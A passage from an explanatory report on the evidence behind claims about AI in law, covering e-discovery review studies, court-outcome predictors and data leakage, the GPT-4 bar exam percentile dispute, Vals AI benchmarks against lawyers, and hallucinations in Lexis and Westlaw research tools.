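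In 2009 one set of tasks used emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant for each request, and the teams could consult that lawyer while they worked. Human reviewers then labelled samples of the documents, including ones the teams had rejected. A team that disagreed with a label could appeal to the senior lawyer, whose decision was final.

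Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, used these results in 2011 to compare software-assisted review with human reviewers who read documents one by one. They measured both against the final labels on five requests. The software-assisted teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, while the human reviewers averaged 59% recall and 32% precision. People on the software-assisted teams had to read only about 2% of the documents. The human reviewers had higher recall on two of the five requests, so the software's clearest advantages were in precision and labour.

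The title of Grossman and Cormack's article says that technology-assisted review "can be" more effective than exhaustive manual review, and the evidence supports no more than that. They had picked the two teams with the best results, and Cormack had led one of them, from the University of Waterloo. The other, the company H5, relied on rules that its experts wrote, so its result is weak evidence about machine learning. The human reviewers were labelling samples for a research exercise, without all the quality checks of a well-run commercial review. The appeals may also have favoured the teams, which had little reason to contest mistaken labels that helped them. William Webber, an information retrieval researcher, re-examined the data the same year and found that the human reviewers varied greatly and that the best were about as reliable as the software-assisted teams.

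### What the courts accepted

In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. It was the first published American decision to approve the method. Peck cited the STAIRS test and Grossman and Cormack's article. He compared the software with the alternatives, keyword search and manual review, without expecting it to be perfect.

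Peck approved a procedure that the other side could check, rather than relying on a seller's accuracy figure. The defendants would train the software in repeated rounds and show the plaintiffs all the non-privileged documents they had used, including irrelevant ones. At the end, they would search a random sample of 2,399 rejected documents for relevant ones the software had missed. The defendants had wanted to stop after the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, but Peck refused to fix a stopping point before seeing the results. When the plaintiffs objected that the method was unreliable, he replied that it was too early to tell. A district judge upheld his decision that April.

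These arrangements largely explain why this claim fared better than IBM's. IBM's recall figures came from internal studies, and its customers saw only what their searches had found. In the TREC tests, outsiders set the tasks and sampled the rejected documents. In a lawsuit, the opponent has a strong interest in finding out what is missing.

A low percentage of relevant documents in the final sample can still hide a poor search. Suppose 12 of the 2,399 rejected documents sampled are relevant, or 0.5%. In a rejected pile of three million, that rate means the review missed about 15,000 relevant documents. If the review found another 15,000, its recall was only 50%. The opponent therefore needs an estimate of recall as well as the sample percentage. It is less settled how much else the opponent may inspect. The defendants in *Da Silva Moore* offered to show their training documents, and later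 courts have disagreed about whether a party that makes no such offer can be forced to show its own.

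## Programs said to predict court decisions

Most tests of programs said to predict court decisions have used cases that courts had already decided, often with input taken from the ruling itself. Such programs should be easier to check than a document search, because anyone can compare a forecast with the court's eventual ruling, while nobody knows how many relevant documents a search has missed.

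### How a predictor is built

Researchers collect decided cases and label each with its outcome, such as "violation" or "no violation". They then turn each case into numbers, some by coding details such as the subject, the lower court and the judges, others by counting the words in a document. A learning algorithm called a classifier finds combinations of these numbers that tend to go with each outcome. The researchers test it on cases they kept out of the training and report the share it gets right.

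The share of decisions a program predicts correctly means little without the score that a trivial rule, such as always guessing the most common outcome, gets on the same cases. The date of the input also matters, because a real forecaster has only documents written before the ruling.

### 79% on human rights cases

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) used 584 of the court's judgments on inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation in exactly half the judgments on each subject.

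The group deleted the part of each judgment that announces the result. They counted how often 2,000 common words and short phrases appeared in the rest, and grouped phrases that tend to appear in the same cases into 30 topics. The classifier gave each phrase or topic a weight for or against a violation. They trained it on nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every case had been tested.

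The best version of the classifier averaged 79% accuracy, and reached 84% on fair-trial cases. Guessing would have scored 50%, so it had picked up some pattern. But the Court's real judgments are far from evenly split between violations and non-violations. One of the paper's reviewers, whose comments appear in PeerJ's *Review History* (2016), reported that a basic search for fair-trial cases returned at least 8,000 violations and at least 900 non-violations. Always guessing "violation" would be right in about 90% of those cases, more often than a classifier that was right 84% of the time on both kinds of case. Such a classifier could still help pick out unusual cases, since about 37% of those it marked "no violation" would be non-violations, compared with 10% of all cases.

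Most applicants never get a judgment. In 2015 the Court issued 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications. It does not report those applications, so Aletras and colleagues could not include them. A lawyer with a new application mainly wants to know whether it will lead to a judgment, which the 79% figure does not measure.

### Facts written after the decision

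The more serious problem is where the text came from. The most useful section of the judgments was the one on the circumstances of the case, which alone gave 76%. It recounts what happened to the applicant and looks like neutral background, but it can reveal the result:

1. The applicant and the government send the Court their documents. Aletras and colleagues had no access to these.
2. The judges consider the case and form a view of who should win.
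3. The judges and their staff write the judgment, including the account of the facts. By then they know which facts matter to the result, and may give those more space.
4. The Court publishes the judgment. The researchers delete the announced result but keep the account of the facts.
5. The classifier learns which wording goes with which result, and the researchers test it on other accounts written in the same way.

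Testing a program on published judgments can involve data leakage, a flaw in which the test material contains information that would not be available in real use. Suppose a prisoner complains about an overcrowded cell. Drafters who are about to find a violation may state the floor space per prisoner and the months he spent there, while those about to reject the complaint may dwell on a grievance procedure he never used. A classifier that links mentions of floor space with violations will then do well on published judgments, but a lawyer with a new case has no such account to enter because nobody has written the judgment yet.

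The same reviewer, who had a legal background and no training in quantitative methods, noticed this before publication. In the first draft, Aletras and colleagues claimed to use only text available to the judges before they made any decision. The reviewer objected that nobody could use the method until the judgment was published. The researchers dropped the claim, called the judgments a "crude" proxy for the parties' documents, and conceded that the Court might word the facts to fit the outcome.

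They also gave reasons to think the effect was limited. The Court usually relies on national courts for the facts, it has to appear impartial, and the parties rarely dispute the facts. The reviewer replied that judges could still reasonably emphasise the facts that mattered to their conclusion. This is convincing because leakage does not require bias. It is not known how much the leakage raised the 79% figure.

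In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) gave the same task to 41 final-year students, who read the facts sections of fair-trial judgments and said whether the Court had found a violation. The students were right about 51% of the time, while always guessing "violation" would have been right 60% of the time. Those who had studied human rights law did no better than computer science students. However, the students each judged about 44 cases in eight hours, and experienced practitioners might have done better. The result is consistent with the classifier having found either patterns that readers miss or traces of the decision in the wording.

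Many other studies have the same flaw or a worse one. Kapoor and colleagues cite Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride's review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) did so. Most of the others used the text of the final judgment, sometimes with the verdict still in it. Accuracy was much lower in the few studies that made real forecasts, though Kapoor and colleagues give no figure.

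Press coverage of the 79% figure mostly ignored these limits. The announcement's headline was *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), and a legal news site called its report *The robot judge*. Nikolaos Aletras, the lead author, was more careful, saying that he and his colleagues did not expect AI to replace judges or lawyers, and suggesting that it be used to spot patterns in cases. The paper describes its limits at length, but its abstract says that the models "can predict the court's decisions".

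### 70% on the Supreme Court

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, took much more care to exclude later information. They predicted whether the US Supreme Court would reverse the decision under review in about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. They used a database in which experts had coded details such as the legal issue and the lower court, and added measures of how each justice had voted before. Their method, a random forest, trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and averages the results. For each yearly term, they used only trees trained on earlier terms.

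One questionable input is the time between the oral argument and the decision, which the program uses because the quickest decisions are usually unanimous. A user can update this figure while waiting, as Katz and colleagues say, but its final value is known only on the day of the ruling. The published accuracy may therefore overstate what a client could learn when deciding whether to appeal.

Katz and colleagues' program got 70.2% of cases right. They considered a coin toss too weak a comparison, so they used a rule that always guesses the most common outcome of the previous ten terms. That rule got 67.5% right. The program's lead of 2.7 percentage points was small, but too large to be chance. The comparison was demanding because they chose ten terms after seeing that this length gave the rule nearly its best accuracy.

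Court watchers often use an even simpler rule and always guess that the Court will reverse. This rule would have been right in 63% of cases in the 35 terms before the study, but in only about 40% over the two centuries, because the Court used to affirm more often. Katz and colleagues report that their program comfortably beat both rules for more than a century, but did less well against them under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. Those recent years matter more than the long-run average to a lawyer with a case today.

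The news site Digital Trends compared the program's 70% with 66% for human experts. But no expert had forecast the cases of 1816, so the two figures cannot come from the same cases. An earlier project had made a proper comparison. *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions* (Epstein, 2004) describes how two political scientists and two legal academics set out to forecast every case argued in the 2002–3 term. According to Legal Futures, their statistical model got 75% right and the legal experts 59%. This is much stronger evidence because the forecasts came before the rulings. However, the model worked only for the nine justices then on the Court, so it became unusable when the membership changed.

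Some people do much better than those experts. Josh Blackman, who co-wrote the 2017 study and founded a prediction league called FantasySCOTUS, recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the league's best players got up to 85% right. That figure somewhat overstates human forecasting skill, since in any large contest a few players finish on top partly by luck.

### Testing forecasts under real conditions

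Kapoor and colleagues argue that an evaluation should reflect how people will use the system. For a program that forecasts court decisions, that means testing it with only the documents a lawyer would have at the time of the forecast.

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used 102,721 American civil cases to train and test a program that estimated, at each filing, the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They trained the program on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

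The forecasts were right for 61% of filings, while always guessing a settlement would have been right for 45%. A version that used only basic information, such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, reached 58%. Adding the text of the filings, the results of similar cases, and the records of the judges and law firms raised accuracy by only three points. After Lera and colleagues allowed for the length of the case, they found that the forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on.

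The program was right 97% of the time when it gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, and 95% of the time when it gave a loss a probability that high. Such confident forecasts, wins and losses together, covered only about one filing in twenty, but a seller could truthfully advertise "97% accurate" without mentioning that. Lawyers might also have found many of these cases easy. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers judge their own cases poorly, but that research covered other cases, so it can't show that the program would beat lawyers on these.

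Besides the gaps in case files, Kapoor and colleagues had given two reasons to expect modest results: judges interpret arguments differently, and the law changes. The 61% figure fits that view, although the most confident forecasts show that the record is sometimes enough to predict the outcome.

Kapoor and colleagues apply the same argument to programs that courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. One widely used program, COMPAS, was right about 65% of the time, no better than people without a background in criminal justice. Another, the Public Safety Assessment, drew on data from 1.5 million cases across the United States. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in those data, so a risk score based on the national figures could be badly wrong there. They add that sellers promise full automation, but when a tool performs badly,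 they point to fine print against relying on it alone.

Narrow tools that have all the information they need seem more promising than programs said to predict court decisions. The US Social Security Administration uses a program to check benefit decisions for mistakes that would probably lead a court to send the case back. For example, it flags a refusal that never addresses one of the claimant's medical problems. People can check whether the program is right because the claim and the decision contain everything needed to find that mistake.

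### Language models and undecided cases

Large language models add the risk of contamination, because their training text may include past rulings and news reports about them. Researchers can avoid this by testing a model on cases decided after its training ended.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025–26 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual accuracy measures overstated their ability. Much of their success with individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysing the case. They also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Developers have since released stronger models. To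 show that these do better, researchers would have to compare them with a rule that predicts each justice will vote with their usual side.

In June 2026, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* published forecasts of a single case, *Chatrie v. United States*, before the ruling. The case was about a warrant for Google's location data on phones near a bank robbery. The testers gave three commercial products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, the same briefs and argument transcript. All three predicted that the Court would reverse, although 14 of the 15 appeal judges had voted to affirm. Always guessing a reversal, which was right in 63% of the recent cases that Katz and colleagues counted, would have given the same prediction. The testers say that one case, with one run per product, cannot establish accuracy.

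*The Economist* chose a better design for a contest in which members of the public and language models forecast several cases from the same term. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited people to enter before the Court ruled. The models' forecasts can then be compared with people's forecasts of the same cases.

Other claims are harder to assess. The advocate Neal Katyal gave a talk about using Harvey to predict the justices' questions at oral argument, and showed examples. A critic on LexBlog objected that he had not shown the full output. Without it, nobody can tell how many predicted questions the justices never asked.

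In an early 2026 survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 American law firms, 62% nevertheless said that AI could forecast cases accurately, with some limitations, according to ACEDS, an association for electronic evidence specialists. Lawyers more often use these forecasts to look for weaknesses in their own strategy than to calculate the odds of winning. Even a wrong forecast can help with that if it points to a real weakness.

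## Contests between AI and lawyers, from the bar exam to legal research

Most legal work, unlike a prediction of a court's decision, can't be checked against a ruling, so companies and researchers have often tested software by giving it and a group of people the same task and comparing their scores.

### Five confidentiality agreements

In February 2018 LawGeex, an Israeli company that sold contract-review software, announced that AI had overtaken lawyers "for the first time in a staple of the legal profession". The task was to spot issues in non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which a business promises to keep another's information confidential. According to LawGeex's *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), 20 US-trained lawyers and the software reviewed the same five NDAs. The software scored 94% and took 26 seconds, while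 the lawyers averaged 85% and took 92 minutes on average.

Each lawyer had up to four hours to look for 30 legal issues, such as an arbitration clause, according to Terms.Law's *Artificial Intelligence Evaluates Contracts Better Than Lawyers* (2018). The "accuracy" that LawGeex reported was not simply the share of issues found. As Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018) explains, it was the F-measure, which combines precision and recall:

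F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that never flags anything scores zero on this measure, but missed issues and false alarms count equally. If the contracts contain 100 issues, a lawyer who finds 95 and raises 29 false alarms scores about 85%, and so does one who finds 76 and raises 3 false alarms. Most clients would prefer the first lawyer, but readers can't tell from the scores of 94% and 85% which side missed more issues.

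LawGeex was testing its own product, though it took some precautions. A lawyer it described as independent, Christopher Ray, administered the test and measured the results. Law professors advised on it, and the organisers compared each review with model answers by senior academic lawyers. LawGeex said the software had never processed the five NDAs before. Law Gazette reported that the NDAs were publicly available, so outsiders have to take the company's word that none was in the training material. The company also chose a type of contract that suited its software, and the public might never have heard of the contest if the software had lost.

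The press release's headline called AI "more accurate than lawyers", which was true of the average lawyer. According to LawGeex, the best lawyer matched the software's 94%, while Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reported that two lawyers reached 95%. Either way, the software did not beat the best lawyers. The lowest-scoring lawyer averaged 67%, and one lawyer found only 55% of the issues in one NDA. This spread may matter more to a business than the nine-point gap between the software and the average lawyer, because a business can rarely be sure that its best reviewer will read every contract.

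Twenty lawyers are enough to show that lawyers vary a lot, but five NDAs are too few to show how the software would do on other NDAs, and they provide no evidence about how it would do on leases or loan agreements. NDAs are also unusually repetitive. The contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams pointed out in Adams Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts* that the same issues turn up in one after another.

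Adams worked for a competitor, LegalSifter, but he accepted the reported scores and objected to what the test measured. One of the issues was whether an NDA contained a no-soliciting clause, which restricts a party from approaching the other's staff. A reviewer who finds the clause also needs to know whether it bans hiring those people or only approaching them. The reviewer then has to propose a change, which LawGeex's software also did but the test did not measure. Adams also complained that the lawyers had no checklist, which a careful company would have given them. That objection is weaker, because Artificial Lawyer reports that they worked from a set of clause definitions.

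Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the test, thought it understated the software's advantage because the lawyers gave the NDAs their full attention, whereas in practice they might read them while waiting for a plane. She and Adams both identified real differences between the test and ordinary work, but these would shift the result in opposite directions, so nobody can say how large the gap in accuracy would be in an office. The software's speed advantage of more than 200 to 1 is more certain, although the comparison leaves out the time a person would need to check its output.

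### GPT-4 and the top 10% of the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". In the technical report, OpenAI described its percentile estimates as conservative. The bar exam result became one of the best-known claims about AI and law.

The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use. It takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two practical tasks in which candidates use supplied materials to write documents such as memos. Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who built the Supreme Court predictor, ran the test with colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company.

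The final version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4's score as 297 points, compared with the 298 OpenAI had reported. Most states that use the exam require 270 or less. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for the average student.

The percentile for a score of 297 depends on who else took the exam. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a likely source in a footnote to an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who relied on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". A chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

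Most people who take the exam in February have failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters score much lower than first-time candidates, so a score looks better in February than in July. Eric Martínez kept GPT-4's score the same and changed only the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
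|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from published Illinois charts. For the others, Martínez had to estimate how scores are distributed:

1. He took the average score of first-time candidates, 287.6, from official data on the multiple-choice half.
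2. He assumed that scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution and calculated its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The standard deviation is the pass mark minus the average, divided by z, the number of standard deviations from the average at which the known share of candidates fails.
3. On the resulting curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark.
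4. To compare GPT-4 only with those who passed, he removed everyone below 270. Of the remaining 69%, the share that GPT-4 beat is (62 − 31) ÷ 69, or about 45%.

Martínez's abstract gives this last figure as about the 48th percentile, and others have repeated it, but in his tables a score of 300 is at the 48th percentile. The difference hardly matters, since by either figure GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of those who passed.

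The 15th percentile for essays is less certain. Martínez assumed that everyone who scored below 135 on the written half had failed the exam, and left them out, though he acknowledged that this assumption was implausible. Someone can pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers. Including such people would probably raise GPT-4's essay percentile somewhat.

He had more serious doubts about the essay marks themselves. Official graders receive detailed guidelines for each question, train together, and practise on 30 essays until they mark consistently. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, graded GPT-4's essays, knowing that GPT-4 had written them. They compared the essays with "good" answers published by state bar authorities, whose scores are unknown. They had also given GPT-4 the essay questions one part at a time because this produced more detailed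 answers.

Katz and colleagues agreed that they could not reproduce the official grading, but said they had marked conservatively and that other readers gave samples the same marks or higher. A small error would still matter for the percentile. Martínez calculated that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer on the written half, it would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half. The pass is much safer, because GPT-4 scored about 28 points above the usual passing mark.

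Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% correct over 50 runs, but the score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when he simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Among July candidates, those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles on the multiple-choice half. An ordinary user would probably have written a prompt closer to the plain one.

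In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion and called the 90th percentile conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason answers the objection that most February candidates had already failed once. But they agreed with Martínez that the lack of official data makes any percentile uncertain. Their final paper compares GPT-4's total score with the states' pass marks, which is a sounder test of whether it passed.

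OpenAI's statement was therefore roughly true of February candidates, but readers would have understood "test takers" to mean a typical group. Even the comparison with people who passed has a weakness, since candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. The correction also spread less widely than the claim. In August 2026, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) still cited GPT-4 as outperforming 90% of exam takers.

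Later models have also done better on multiple-choice questions than on written work. On four Indian multiple-choice law exams, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the highest human scores, according to *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025). On three written papers from another Indian exam, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total than the model's. On *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, most strong models do better on exam questions than on legal consultation. A high exam score is therefore better evidence of legal knowledge than of how well a model would advise a client.

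### Two hundred research questions

Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, used tasks closer to lawyers' ordinary work. Its first legal report, in February 2025, compared four vendors' products with lawyers on seven tasks, including summarising documents and answering questions about them. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reported that the products often did as well as the lawyers or better. The lawyers did better on multi-step research in EDGAR, the public database of US company filings. They scored 70.1% and the only product entered scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

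The next report in Vals AI's *VLAIR* series, published in October 2025, covered legal research. Large law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, with reference answers and sources. Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions. They could use any research tool without generative AI, including the usual legal databases.

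Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. At least two people graded each answer, on three criteria with different weights:

- Accuracy, worth 50%, meant that the answer was correct and complete.
- Authoritativeness, worth 40%, meant that it cited valid and relevant law, including the sources in the reference answer.
- Appropriateness, worth 10%, meant that it was clear enough to send to a colleague or client.

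The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers, and were ahead on each criterion. LawNext reported that the lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, while ChatGPT scored about 80%, as did the specialised products on average. The specialised products' main advantage over ChatGPT was in citing sources, where they led by six points.

A lawyer could score 70% without ever reaching a wrong conclusion, because these percentages are not the share of questions answered correctly. Suppose each of her answers reaches the right conclusion but leaves out a minor point, which earns two of the three points for accuracy. Each cites valid law but not the strongest source, which earns two of three for authoritativeness. If every answer is also perfectly clear, her score is 33 + 27 + 10, or 70%.

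The lawyers' brevity may explain part of the result. Vals AI found that the lawyers scored zero less often than the AI products, and more often gave correct answers that earned only partial credit. It attributes this to their shorter, more direct style, since a brief answer is more likely to omit something in the reference answer. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers relied on the definition in the statute and one unsuitable case, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. A client relying on the answer would have needed those exceptions, so the low mark seems fair, though on other questions a busy partner might have preferred the shorter answer.

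The lawyers did better when a question assumed some knowledge of the business. One question asked about California's remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers realised that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. AI products gave answers about real estate or cited the wrong provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%. Overall, the lawyers were ahead on four of the ten types of question.

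Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. These figures imply that the AI products led by about 21 points over the whole test, but the overall scores show a lead of between 5 and 9. The overall scores are safer to quote.

The grading was also imperfect. When ChatGPT declined to say where to find the limits on campaign contributions, the graders gave it some credit, and Vals AI could not explain why. But blind grading by at least two people is a clear improvement on how the GPT-4 essays were graded, and the questions came from law firms rather than from a company whose product was in the test.

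Each question told the products which jurisdiction's law to search, which spared them part of the work, but they had to answer from a single prompt and could not use features designed for longer research. The lawyers could not ask what a question meant. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* points out that they also had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back a weak answer. The lawyers' 69% therefore measures how they did working alone on a test, and a firm's finished advice might have scored higher.

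The ban on generative AI made the comparison cleaner, but it meant the test could not show how well lawyers work with these products. A firm deciding whether to buy one needs to know whether its lawyers would do better with it than without it. Lawyers using AI might do better than either alone, or they might accept wrong answers that they would have avoided in their own research.

### The products that were missing

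The three largest legal research platforms were absent from the October results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not enter and gave LawNext no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. LexisNexis had already withdrawn from the February report, citing timing.

Vals AI lets vendors withdraw their products before it publishes the results. This makes companies more willing to take part, but it also biases the published results. Suppose eight products score between 60% and 80%, and the vendors of the four weakest withdraw. The published scores would be accurate, but they would make the market look better than it is. According to Artificial Lawyer, at least one large vendor withdrew after taking part in the actual test. Its score is unknown, so its withdrawal is not evidence that it did badly.

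Large vendors had other reasons to stay out. Some complained that products change too much in the three months between a test and its publication. A well-known company also has more to lose from a narrow defeat than a start-up does. But most lawyers use the big platforms, and they cannot learn from the October report how those platforms compare with ChatGPT or with a lawyer.

Thomson Reuters has since published results from its own benchmark. Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, argued for the company that bar exam questions and single prompts do not reflect how legal work happens. That is a reasonable criticism of both the GPT-4 test and the Vals AI report. In August, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) described the company's evaluation of its CoCounsel product on 50 complex tasks that experienced attorneys had reviewed.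 These tasks may well be more realistic, but as with LawGeex, the company that sells the product also designed the test.

### Where models stood in late 2026

Vals AI has since introduced a harder research test, *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Each question has a list of required points, about nine on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it covers them all. A model has up to three hours to search case law and the web before answering. On November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by correctly answering 55.77% of the 208 private questions. Three other models were tied one question behind it, so the test does not show which of the four is best.

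The 55.77% does not mean that models have become worse since 2025, when products scored up to 78%, because the questions are different and an answer that would have earned most of the credit in the earlier test can now earn none. Scores on the new test have risen quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scores only 20.67% on the same questions.

On average, the models did about three times as well on health law as on family law. Every model did worse when it had to reconcile several authorities, for example where courts disagree or two sets of rules interact. Vals AI gives no lawyers' score for this test, so the results don't show whether the best models do better than lawyers on these harder questions. If lawyers also missed one required point in many of their answers, 55.77% could be a very good result.

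The best-supported claim that AI beat lawyers is still the one from October 2025. In that test, blind graders on average preferred AI products' answers to short questions about American law over answers from lawyers working without generative AI. Models have improved so much since then that repeating the test would probably show a larger gap. The LawGeex result is weaker evidence, but it makes it believable that AI can also beat lawyers at finding standard clauses in simple contracts.

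Both tests supplied the question and either the documents or the jurisdiction. Lawyers often define the question and gather this information themselves, starting from a client who does not know which facts matter. A higher average also does not show that an answer is safe to use unchecked, since the AI products in the October test received more scores of zero than the lawyers did. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on that report, noted that it left out research for court filings, where lawyers relying on public chatbots have had the most trouble.

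## Research tools sold as free of hallucinations

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, began selling lawyers AI tools that search the companies' own databases before answering. The companies advertised these tools as a way to avoid hallucinations, such as the cases that public chatbots invent. LexisNexis sold Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters sold two tools: AI-Assisted Research, which searches Westlaw's cases and statutes, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's how-to guides and articles for lawyers. Magesh and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, tested all three in 2024 and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

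### From question to cited answer

The tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The companies publish few details, but a typical system works in four steps:

1. The software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding.
2. A search compares these numbers with those of the documents in the database and picks out the closest matches, often with the help of keywords and filters.
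3. The software puts passages from those documents into a prompt, together with the question.
4. A language model writes an answer from the prompt, and the software links the citations to the documents.

Magesh and colleagues liken giving a model search results to an open-book exam. If someone asks what year a court decided an obscure case, a model working from memory may produce a plausible but wrong date. If the search finds the case, the model can copy the date from the record.

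The search often fails when a question needs legal analysis before anyone can look up the answer. One bar exam question used in the test asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The search can also retrieve irrelevant material because the wording is similar. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

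A document on the right subject may come from the wrong court or no longer be good law. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on car searches, as valid, and supported this by citing the case that had overruled it. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the answer, and left out cases that Westlaw had flagged as overruled. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad citations also removed the user's best clue that the statement was wrong.

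Even a publisher's own database can contain invented law. In June 2023 a judge attached a fake case to a ruling as a warning, and both Westlaw and Lexis published the fake case's full text with working links, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within days.

A model can also misstate what the right document says. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered how much a fraudster owed the banks that had lent on false applications. Westlaw's tool produced an answer saying that a bank gets back part of its money when it receives the property that secured the loan, the opposite of what the Court held. Another of the tool's answers said that an appeals court had found a federal law unconstitutional, when the court had rejected that argument.

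Finally, a model may base its answer on a mistake in the question. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes a trial run in which researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 decision that established a right to same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but the tool attributed her supposed dissent to her views on international copyright.

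The tools showed which documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and identify likely causes of the hallucinations. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
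| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply or was out of date | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model accepted a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from the sources it retrieved, while those of Westlaw's tool came mostly from how the model used its sources. Better search would therefore have improved Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool.

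### What the sellers promised

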